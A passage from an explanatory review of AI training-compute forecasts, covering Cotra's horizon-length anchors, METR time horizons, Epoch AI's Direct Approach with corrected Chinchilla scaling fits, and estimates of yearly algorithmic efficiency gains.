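The estimates also depend on what researchers believed at the time about how much data larger networks need. With α at 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs only 6.3 times as many samples. Under the later Chinchilla rule, data grows in proportion to parameters. Jacob Hilton, commenting on nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would then need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. Her 3e14 parameters are about 1,700 times GPT-3's,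 so the same reasoning, starting from GPT-3, would raise her compute estimate about fourfold, which is small next to the factor of a million between the midpoints of her short and long horizons.

The choice of horizon is also a choice of training method. A developer who waits a subjective year for each piece of feedback pays for a year of computation per sample, and Cotra listed several ways to avoid this:

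- **Faster feedback.** People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also imitate experts directly.
- **Short steps of reasoning.** A model can learn single steps, chain many of them together to reach a good decision, and then learn to produce that decision directly. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero in a similar way.
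- **Skills that carry over.** A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic from small numbers can probably apply them to much larger ones.
- **Simple long-term strategies.** OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 looked only about two minutes ahead in games of around 20 minutes. Its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy.
- **Shorter jobs.** A venture capitalist's assessment of one company takes days, even if the career takes decades.
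- **Idle time.** If an action takes a year to show its effect, the model doesn't have to run for the whole year. Simulating the consequences may take much less compute than running the model.

Cotra expected these methods to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how. She thought they were more likely to shorten horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

Most training would mix long and short samples, so the compute required depends on the average horizon. Cotra built a simple model in which a fraction q of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies training compute by about 150,000. When q is 0.8, only one sample in two million lasts 32 years, yet those samples account for more than half of the average and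 therefore more than half of the compute. Nobody knew in 2020 what share of long samples a transformative model would need.

### What early experiments found about delayed feedback

In Cotra's formula, a horizon a thousand times longer always requires a thousand times as much experience. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a version of this relationship on a toy problem. They showed a network handwritten digits one at a time and rewarded it for each correct label. The digits were unrelated, so only the current answer affected the current reward. But they made the training algorithm spread the credit for each reward over roughly the last h answers, with h between 1 and 256. A larger h makes it harder to tell which answer earned the reward.

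They derived an approximate formula for the noise in the gradient that the algorithm estimates:

$$\text{noise} \approx \Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

Σ is the noise from the task itself, and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the bracket is zero, and for large h it grows in proportion to h. Since averaging over twice as much data halves the noise, the amount of data needed should also have a fixed part plus a part proportional to h. This pattern closely matched the number of digits that networks needed to reach 99 percent accuracy, although the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks.

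Because part of the training requirement is fixed, a long horizon can require much less training than Cotra's formula implies. Suppose a task needs a million interactions regardless of the horizon, h, and another thousand for each unit of h. Increasing h from 1 to 1,000 then roughly doubles the total. At a horizon of a million, the fixed million interactions hardly matter, and the total grows almost in proportion to h, as Cotra assumed. Hilton and colleagues didn't know whether realistic tasks ever reach that point. Their toy problem also left out exploration, the search for any behaviour that earns a reward, which can be the hardest part of a long task.

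Hilton and colleagues also extrapolated that even an infinitely large network would need 18 million interactions to play the shooting game StarPilot as well as a person does after a few rounds, about 10,000 times as much experience. For a one-against-one version of Dota 2, they crudely estimated a factor of 100 to 1,000. The networks started from nothing, while people already know how to recognize objects, and Hilton and colleagues expected networks that had already learned useful representations to need less practice. Today's language models do start with such representations, so these factors are mainly of historical interest.

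### Week-long tasks on a short budget

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now has more direct evidence about long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

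Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length is the delay before feedback during training. The two would be about equal if models could learn week-long tasks only by working for a full week before being graded.

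Cotra's formula shows what that would take. A network with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters needs about 1.7e12 samples. At 40 hours per sample and 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, training would take about 1e30 FLOP, yet Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 1e26. By the same formula, 1e26 FLOP allows an average horizon of only about ten seconds. Even if better methods have since cut the number of samples a hundredfold, it would be under 20 minutes. (The estimate assumes that current models aren't much smaller than GPT-3, since a smaller network would leave room for a longer horizon.)

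A budget of 1e26 FLOP is also far too small for a network of the size Cotra assumed, 3e14 parameters. By the 6ND rule, it would train the network on only 56 billion tokens, less than a fifth of GPT-3's training text.

Models learned to do long software tasks without spending most of their training on equally long attempts. Pretraining gives feedback on every token. For reinforcement learning, developers used coding and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Some attempts at these problems presumably last a long time, but the average can stay short. If one attempt in 100,000 lasts eight hours and all the others last a second, the average is 1.3 seconds, and the long attempts use about a fifth of the compute.

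Reinforcement learning may be taking up a growing share of compute. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold, which the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* links to the expansion of reinforcement learning. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

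Cotra described much of this route in 2020. She suggested improving code-writing models through short-horizon reinforcement learning, with rewards for programs that run and pass their tests, but she doubted that such training would be enough for a transformative model. The success on week-long software tasks is therefore good evidence for her short-horizon anchor, at least for work that a computer can check.

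### How much the measurements can bear

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. A model doesn't reliably solve every task shorter than its time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

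A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This explains some of the early progress in time horizons, but not the later gains.

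The exact lengths of the time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

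Real jobs may produce a much larger discrepancy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons predicted from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the predictions are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it matters less for the question about training. If the working week were also too long by a factor of 40, the corrected horizon would be one hour, still far longer than the ten seconds that Cotra's formula allows.

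### Skills that may still need long practice

The better reply to the short-horizon view is that models have learned the long tasks that give quick, reliable feedback but not yet the others. METR's November update included work that requires judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

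Poor judgment can have causes other than a long horizon. Scoring an argument takes minutes, but it may be hard because people disagree about the right score. Choosing a research direction is closer to the long-horizon tasks Cotra had in mind, because the result may not be clear for years.

Her main argument was about learning on the job, which METR's tasks hardly test. The tasks come with complete instructions and require little background knowledge, so METR compares the models' performance to that of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who has spent a year on a project knows a great deal that isn't in the instructions. Finishing a week-long assignment doesn't show that a model could learn as much as that employee from a year in the same job.

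Even if some skills require feedback after a full year, the compute needed depends on how many year-long samples the model has to see. For Cotra's network, training entirely on one-second samples would take 6.5e30 FLOP. If 1 percent of the samples lasted a year instead, the total would be 2e36 FLOP. If one in 30,000 did, the share suggested by the genome anchor, the total would be 7e33, and if one in a billion did, it would hardly change. No experiment has measured what share of samples must be this long for the skills that models still lack.

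## Extrapolating scaling laws until output passes for human

Cotra's calculation depends on guesses about how much a brain computes and how long a model must wait for feedback. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, propose a method that needs neither guess. It extrapolates from measurements of how well language models predict text to a model whose writing an expert couldn't tell from a person's. They called it the "Direct Approach" because it uses scaling laws directly instead of estimates from biology.

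### From prediction errors to a judge's verdict

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this scaling law to their errors:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the average error per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. The error on one token, measured in nats, is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability is 50 percent, the error is 0.69 nats.

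A larger model shrinks the second term, and more training text shrinks the third. Neither affects E, the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because people's writing isn't fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" make sense.

Barnett and Besiroglu take E to be the unpredictability of human text itself. The gap L − E is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writers. It also determines how fast a judge can find out whether a person or the model wrote a text. Suppose people write "tea" at some point in a particular sentence 60 percent of the time and the model does so 50 percent of the time. When "tea" appears there, the odds that a person wrote the text rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A perfect judge knows all these probabilities and multiplies the odds by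 the factor for each token. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the right answer by L − E nats per token.

The judge starts at even odds and stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, which is 90 percent confidence. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Since one verdict in ten will be wrong, the log-odds move towards the correct answer by an average of 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. A perfect judge therefore needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens.

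Human judges miss most of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs s times as many tokens as the perfect judge, and they call s the slowdown factor. On average, this is the same as noticing only one piece of evidence in s. The number of tokens for which a model passes as human is then

$$K \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L-E}$$

They propose measuring s by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for quick, well-calibrated verdicts. Epoch AI polled its own staff instead of running such an experiment. The resulting distribution has a median of 53, with 70 percent of the probability between about 10 and 290.

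The derivation also assumes that language has stable statistics, so that evidence builds up at a steady rate over a long text. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language isn't like this, since a word can depend on something many pages earlier.

### The compute needed to pass for one paper

Training takes about 6ND FLOP. For a fixed budget C, the error is lowest when

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

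Solving for the compute that brings the gap L − E down to a target R gives

$$C = 6\left(\frac{A(\alpha+\beta)}{\beta R}\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{B(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha R}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Epoch AI's example of a transformative task is writing scientific papers, and it puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens. With the median slowdown of 53 and the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, the calculation goes as follows:

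- To pass for 5,600 tokens, the model needs a gap of 1.76 × 53 / 5,600, or 0.0166 nats per token.
- The cheapest way to get there is a model with 8.7e13 parameters and 2.2e16 training tokens.
- Training it takes about 1.2e31 FLOP.

For comparison, DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The same law gives it a gap of 0.23 nats, so its output would pass as human for about 410 tokens, or 300 words.

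The result is close to the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, 1e31 FLOP, but small changes to the inputs would end the agreement. Compute grows as the text length to the power 1/α + 1/β, about 6.5 here, so doubling the length multiplies the compute by 88. If the true slowdown factor were a tenth of the assumed one, the compute would be almost three million times higher.

Epoch AI's default distribution for the required length has a median of about 21,000 tokens rather than 5,600, which raises the compute to 6e34 FLOP. If length and slowdown vary independently over their default distributions, the middle 80 percent of the results covers nearly 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticize Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20. Their method has the advantage that an experiment could narrow the range, whereas it's hard to think of one that would show which biological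 anchor is right.

### The same calculation with a corrected fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the constants. They reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. Their constants matched the data much better. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The table uses the unrounded values.

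| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Parameters needed to pass for 5,600 tokens | 8.7e13 | 4.6e13 |
| Training tokens needed | 2.2e16 | 6.2e14 |
| Compute to pass for 5,600 tokens | 1.2e31 FLOP | 1.7e29 FLOP |
| Compute to pass for 21,000 tokens | 6e34 FLOP | 3e32 FLOP |

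The correction reduces the compute about 70-fold for one paper and 200-fold for the longer text. Most of the difference comes from β, which determines how much text the model needs. Yet for a model of Chinchilla's size, the two fits give total errors of 1.92 and 1.97 nats, less than 3 percent apart. (Rounding β and α alone raises the original result for one paper from 1.2e31 to 2.1e31 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of inputs also gives A as 306 instead of 406.4. If that isn't just a misprint, it roughly cancels the effect of the rounding.)

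Uncertainty in E is an even bigger problem, because the method depends on the small gap above it. The two fits' estimates of E differ by 0.12 nats, about seven times the 0.0166-nat gap that the model has to reach. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate, still almost twice that gap. So nobody knows E precisely enough to say when a model has come that close to it.

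Other fits might be just as good. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind data, then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

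The Direct Approach extrapolates much further than that. The models in DeepMind's study had up to about 16 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 5e22 FLOP. Even the corrected result of 1.7e29 FLOP is over three million times that.

DeepMind's advice on dividing a compute budget between parameters and data, drawn from its experiments, is more secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. But a developer can follow it without knowing how large the budget has to be.

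### Why a good Go program would fail the test

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that output indistinguishable from a human's implies human-level competence. For example, if a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end sooner than that. The compute needed to train the program is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for grandmaster-level chess.

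A model can do a task as well as a person without passing for one. If a Go program beat every professional but played so well that a judge recognized it after 20 moves, it would still be far from human level by the Direct Approach's measure. Similarly, a model could write correct proofs in a style that is unmistakably its own. Training a model to pass for human uses compute to copy human habits, including mistakes, that have nothing to do with doing the job.

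For this reason Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound. Epoch AI calls it a soft upper bound, meaning that for a given set of inputs, people can be reasonably confident the requirement isn't higher. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest testing the method by calculating the bound for tic-tac-toe, chess and Go and comparing it with the compute that successful programs used, but their paper doesn't include this test.

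The bound also depends on how discerning the judge is. With a perfect judge, s equals 1, and passing for 5,600 tokens would take 1.6e42 FLOP by the original fit, more than Cotra's total for all of evolution. Assuming a human judge lowers the figure by 11 orders of magnitude but makes passing weaker evidence of competence. The bound holds only if a judge who misses 52 of every 53 pieces of evidence would still notice that a paper's author didn't understand the subject.

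### Turning the bound into a central guess

Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, Barnett moved its distribution down by a few orders of magnitude to get his own estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI. In 2023 his central guess was about 1e32 FLOP using that year's methods, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's forecasting model at first used the bound as the requirement. In July 2023, the organization added an adjustment that reduces the bound's distance from 1e25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths, so a bound of 1e32 becomes 1e30. Epoch AI chose this fraction because it judged that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as language models remain the main approach to AI. With the original fit, the default medians for length and slowdown give 6e34, which the adjustment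 lowers to about 1e32, the same as Barnett's guess. The corrected fit gives about 2e30 after the same adjustment.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) is a later Epoch AI model of how AI automation would affect the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu both contributed to it, but its compute requirement doesn't come from their method. The default assumption is that automating every task in the economy takes a training run of 10^36.5 (about 3e36) effective FLOP, which is 30,000 times Barnett's central guess. Users can choose any value from 1e33 to 1e41.

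Erdil and colleagues call the default a rough central estimate from Cotra's report. It seems high for a central estimate, since 65 percent of Cotra's weight is on anchors with medians of 3e34 FLOP or less. Her figures also assume 2020 methods, while GATE counts effective compute relative to early 2025 methods. If compute requirements halve about every year, as Erdil and colleagues conclude from earlier studies, adjusting for the difference in methods would lower the default by a factor of 20 to 30. But automating every task is a more demanding target than transforming the economy, which could justify a higher number.

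GATE therefore doesn't treat the Direct Approach's bound as an estimate, but it reduces Cotra's very wide distribution to a single threshold, above which its simulated economy is fully automated. A run with the default settings shows the results for only one value, chosen from a range of eight orders of magnitude.

### What rewards and longer reasoning can replace

Hoffmann's formula has terms for parameters and training text but none for reinforcement learning or for the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. A developer who uses either can get a more capable model without reducing the loss L, and the Direct Approach can't measure that progress.

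Recent models suggest that the omission is large. With the methods of 2022, a training run of 1e26 FLOP would produce a model whose output passes for human for about 900 tokens by the original fit and 1,500 by the corrected one. Many of the leading models of 2026 used no more compute than that, and models now finish software tasks that take a person a week. For a model trained on that budget to write even a single paper that passes for human, pretraining would have to be about 1,700 times as efficient as in 2022 by the corrected fit, and more than 100,000 times by the original one. Developers probably reached current capabilities by combining better pretraining with skills that, like the Go program's, don't require passing for human.

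Reinforcement learning's contribution is harder to estimate. METR's time horizons began to grow faster while developers were expanding their use of reinforcement learning, but other things changed too. Qiu and colleagues' Countdown experiments isolate the effect better, since training on rewards more than tripled one model's score without further pretraining. But that gain was on one puzzle whose answers a computer can check, and it can't be converted into a general reduction in pretraining compute.

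For reasoning at inference, GATE does include an exchange rate. If a developer multiplies the compute for each task by ι, the model performs as if its training compute were

$$C_{\text{equivalent}} = C_{\text{train}} \times \iota^{1/m}$$

Erdil and colleagues take m to be between 1 and 2, based on a 2023 review by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. At the default value of 2, running a model 100 times as long is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

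Suppose 1.2e31 FLOP would be enough to train a model that writes good papers, and a developer uses a hundredth of that. Each paper then needs 10,000 times as much inference compute. Writing 5,600 tokens with a model of 8.7e13 parameters normally takes about 1e18 FLOP, so each paper would now take 1e22. The compute saved on training is enough to write more than a billion papers this way. Longer reasoning clearly uses less total compute for a discovery that somebody has to make only once, but the larger training run can use less for routine work that a model does trillions of times.

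Villalobos and Atkinson found that most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and combinations rarely shift more than a few. Extra reasoning helps most when the model can check its results, as a chess engine does when it searches more moves ahead. More attempts won't help if a task is too hard for the underlying model.

These assumptions allow a rough test of GATE's requirement. GATE starts with 10 percent of tasks automated, and by default the share doesn't increase until equivalent training compute reaches about 3e30 effective FLOP. Increasing inference compute by GATE's maximum factor of 100,000 makes a training run of 1e26 FLOP equivalent to one of 3e28. Unless training methods have become 100 times more efficient since the start of 2025, GATE implies that an AI system trained on 1e26 FLOP can't automate any tasks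 beyond the initial 10 percent. This is hard to reconcile with week-long software tasks, although software is a small part of the economy and a change confined to it might not show up in GATE's 10 percent.

### Reasons the requirement could be higher

Developers may not have enough text. Epoch AI takes its figure for the length of a paper from a study of 120 million papers, which at 5,600 tokens each contain about 6.7e11 tokens. The corrected fit requires roughly 900 times as much text, and the original fit 33,000 times as much. By the corrected fit, a model trained once on each of these papers would have a gap of 0.098 nats from the data term alone, so even with infinitely many parameters, its output would pass for human for only about 950 tokens.

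Developers can add other kinds of text and use the same text more than once, but the best general method that Kim and colleagues tested in 2025 was only as good as having about five times as much data. Text written by models might fill the gap, as long as it doesn't simply reproduce their errors. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that GATE leaves out the supply of data.

Hoffmann's formula may also be wrong for much larger models. *Skaling* (2026) compares its accuracy inside and outside the range of the training runs used to fit it. In one collection of runs, its error was 0.77 inside the range and 2.46 far outside it. In another, the error rose from 0.81 to 5.17. An alternative formula sometimes did much better. When both were fitted to an L-shaped selection of runs from the first collection, the alternative's error far outside the range was 1.57 and Hoffmann's was 9.82. Such errors could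 raise or lower the compute requirement.

The compute estimate could also be too low. The fitted E may include mistakes that this type of network can't learn to avoid, for instance because it can't take in enough earlier text at once. The real gap to human writing would then be larger than L − E, and it might never close. If so, imitation with these networks would fail with any amount of compute, and the estimate wouldn't be an upper bound.

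L also measures errors on human text, while the judge reads text from the model. This matters if the model makes rare mistakes. Suppose one in 100 of the model's tokens is a mistake that a person would make only once in a billion tokens. This adds just 0.01 nats to L, because people hardly ever write those tokens and the model assigns them only 1% of its probability. But a judge who reads the model's own output gathers evidence at about 0.15 nats per token, 15 times as fast. The judge can therefore identify a model early even if its error is very low.

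DeepMind's models learned from general text, and scientific text may be harder to imitate. Barnett suggested adding about two orders of magnitude to allow for this. But some of what scientists know isn't in their papers. A paper describes the experiment that worked, but usually leaves out the failed attempts, the feel for an unreliable instrument and the reasons for dropping a promising idea. A model trained only on papers might invent a plausible experiment with plausible results, and a judge who saw only the text couldn't tell that nobody had done it. The model would pass the test without being able to do the research. Learning to do research would take experience in laboratories or realistic simulations, and the Direct Approach includes no compute for that.

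## How fast the same capability becomes cheaper to train

Cotra's estimate assumes the training methods of 2020, and the Direct Approach assumes those of 2022. Applying either figure to a later year requires knowing how much compute the newer methods save. This saving is called the compute-equivalent gain. For a given score s, it is

$$G(s) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

If last year's method needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a certain exam score and this year's needs 2e23, the gain is a factor of 5. A developer can use it to save compute or to get a better model. A developer who uses the full 1e24 FLOP with the new method has 5e24 FLOP of effective compute, measured against last year's method.

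Published estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things, such as small or large models, and new records or repeats of old ones.

### Retraining old and new methods

The most direct way to measure the gain is to train an older and a newer method to the same score and compare the operations each used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Using public code, they trained newer networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The most efficient, Google's EfficientNet from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required therefore fell about 1.7-fold a year, or by half every 16 months.

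This result applies to a score that was easy by 2019. For a score that no 2012 network could reach, C_old has no measured value and can only be estimated by extrapolating the old method's scaling law.

Patel and Han's retraining study is a modern version for language models. It found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model designs between 2019 and 2025. Each model's prediction error depends on the text it has trained on, so Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead, which are noisier. Adding one effect for the data and one for the design explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent. Multiplied together, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

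This rate is probably too low for the leading laboratories. It covers only public methods and only pretraining, at a budget of 1e19 FLOP. Patel and Han also think the main benefit of better designs was to make large runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Small runs benefit little from this. On the other hand, careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

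### Fitting a trend to published models

Retraining the largest models would be too expensive, so researchers also estimate the gain statistically. For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction. They started from a scaling law like Hoffmann's and let each parameter and training token count for more every year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

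People usually say that training efficiency improves threefold a year. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold, which is closer to 2.5-fold a year. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised the separate question of how much of that gain would have applied to a small training run.

This approach is difficult because newer models also tend to be larger. If every 2023 model used more compute than every 2020 model, the data would fit many different ways of dividing the improvement between compute and better training methods.

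Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the effect of compute separately. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(c_m - d_b)\big)$$

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The formula makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

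They then related capability to training compute F:

$$c = k \ln F + q$$

The slope k is how much capability extra compute buys, and q is the quality of the method. To find k, they used families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants to match last year's capability can therefore divide the compute by

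$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, which means it halves every four to five months, considerably faster than Cotra assumed in 2020. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress. The rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in the slope have a large effect. The table shows the annual gain each family would imply on its own, with 95 percent intervals.

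| Family used for the slope | k | Gain among the most capable models | Gain among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures but found no strong reason to exclude them. The last column tracks the models with the highest q at each date, regardless of capability, and its central estimate is ninefold a year. It differs from the previous column because a developer can also top the rankings by using an inefficient method with a lot of compute.

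Developers often train models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The excess can reach 100 times the recommended amount, according to Patel and Han. This makes their training look less efficient than it could be. If the practice has become more common over time, the statistical estimates understate the gain in training efficiency.

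The rate may also have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best capability scores rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning takes extra inference compute, which F doesn't include, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is compute moved from training to inference.

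### What the laboratories disclose

The companies could measure their own gains much better than outsiders can. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how they probably do it and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. It uses the 2025 scaling law to estimate that the old methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 1e26 divided by 3e25, or about 3.3-fold.

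The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 1e25 FLOP. If matching that smaller model with the old methods would take 2.5e25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson prefers this second calculation for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. The 3.3-fold figure is the right one for working out how much effective compute went into the actual 2026 model. He guesses that rumours of tenfold gains a year come from the kind of calculation that produced the 3.3-fold figure.

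Companies rarely publish the scaling laws needed to check such rumours. The most informative public statement came from Kaplan in December 2026. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. He also wrote that pretraining loss is now a much better guide to a model's capability than training compute. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 1e26 FLOP, even without limiting the pace of its research. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the 2026 Claude models used much less than that.

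This is a marked change from the period that Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 study covered, when growing compute contributed more to progress than better methods did. Kaplan has a stake in the question because Anthropic wants regulators to rely less on compute thresholds, but he also has data that nobody outside the company can see.

Kaplan gives no annual rate, but Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a rough estimate. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in early 2023, at about 2e25 FLOP. Suppose a Claude model of August 2026 took 1e26 FLOP and was ahead of GPT-5, released in August 2025, by one more year of progress at the usual rate. Its capability would be 3.2, or 1.6 above GPT-4's. Five times as much compute accounts for 0.27 of the difference, leaving 1.33 for better methods over 3.4 years. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall about tenfold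 a year, or between 7-fold and 30-fold using the slopes of individual Llama families. A smaller training run would imply a faster fall. Kaplan's statement therefore fits the upper part of Ho and colleagues' range better than it fits threefold a year.

Much of this progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. By pretraining loss alone, Anthropic's methods would appear not to have improved from June 2024 to February 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite its lower pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, so not all of the rise in scores counts as an efficiency gain.

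*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that capability scores did not speed up nearly as much and that researchers disagree about why. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on more code like it could lower the loss without making the models much better at anything else. Larger training runs would also lower the loss. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore not evidence that efficiency is improving seven times as fast.

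### Catching up with a capability that someone has reached

Frontier progress is the gain in capability that a developer gets from better methods on a given budget. Catch-up progress is how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability at lower cost after someone has demonstrated it. It is easier to measure than frontier progress because both the first model and its cheaper successors exist.

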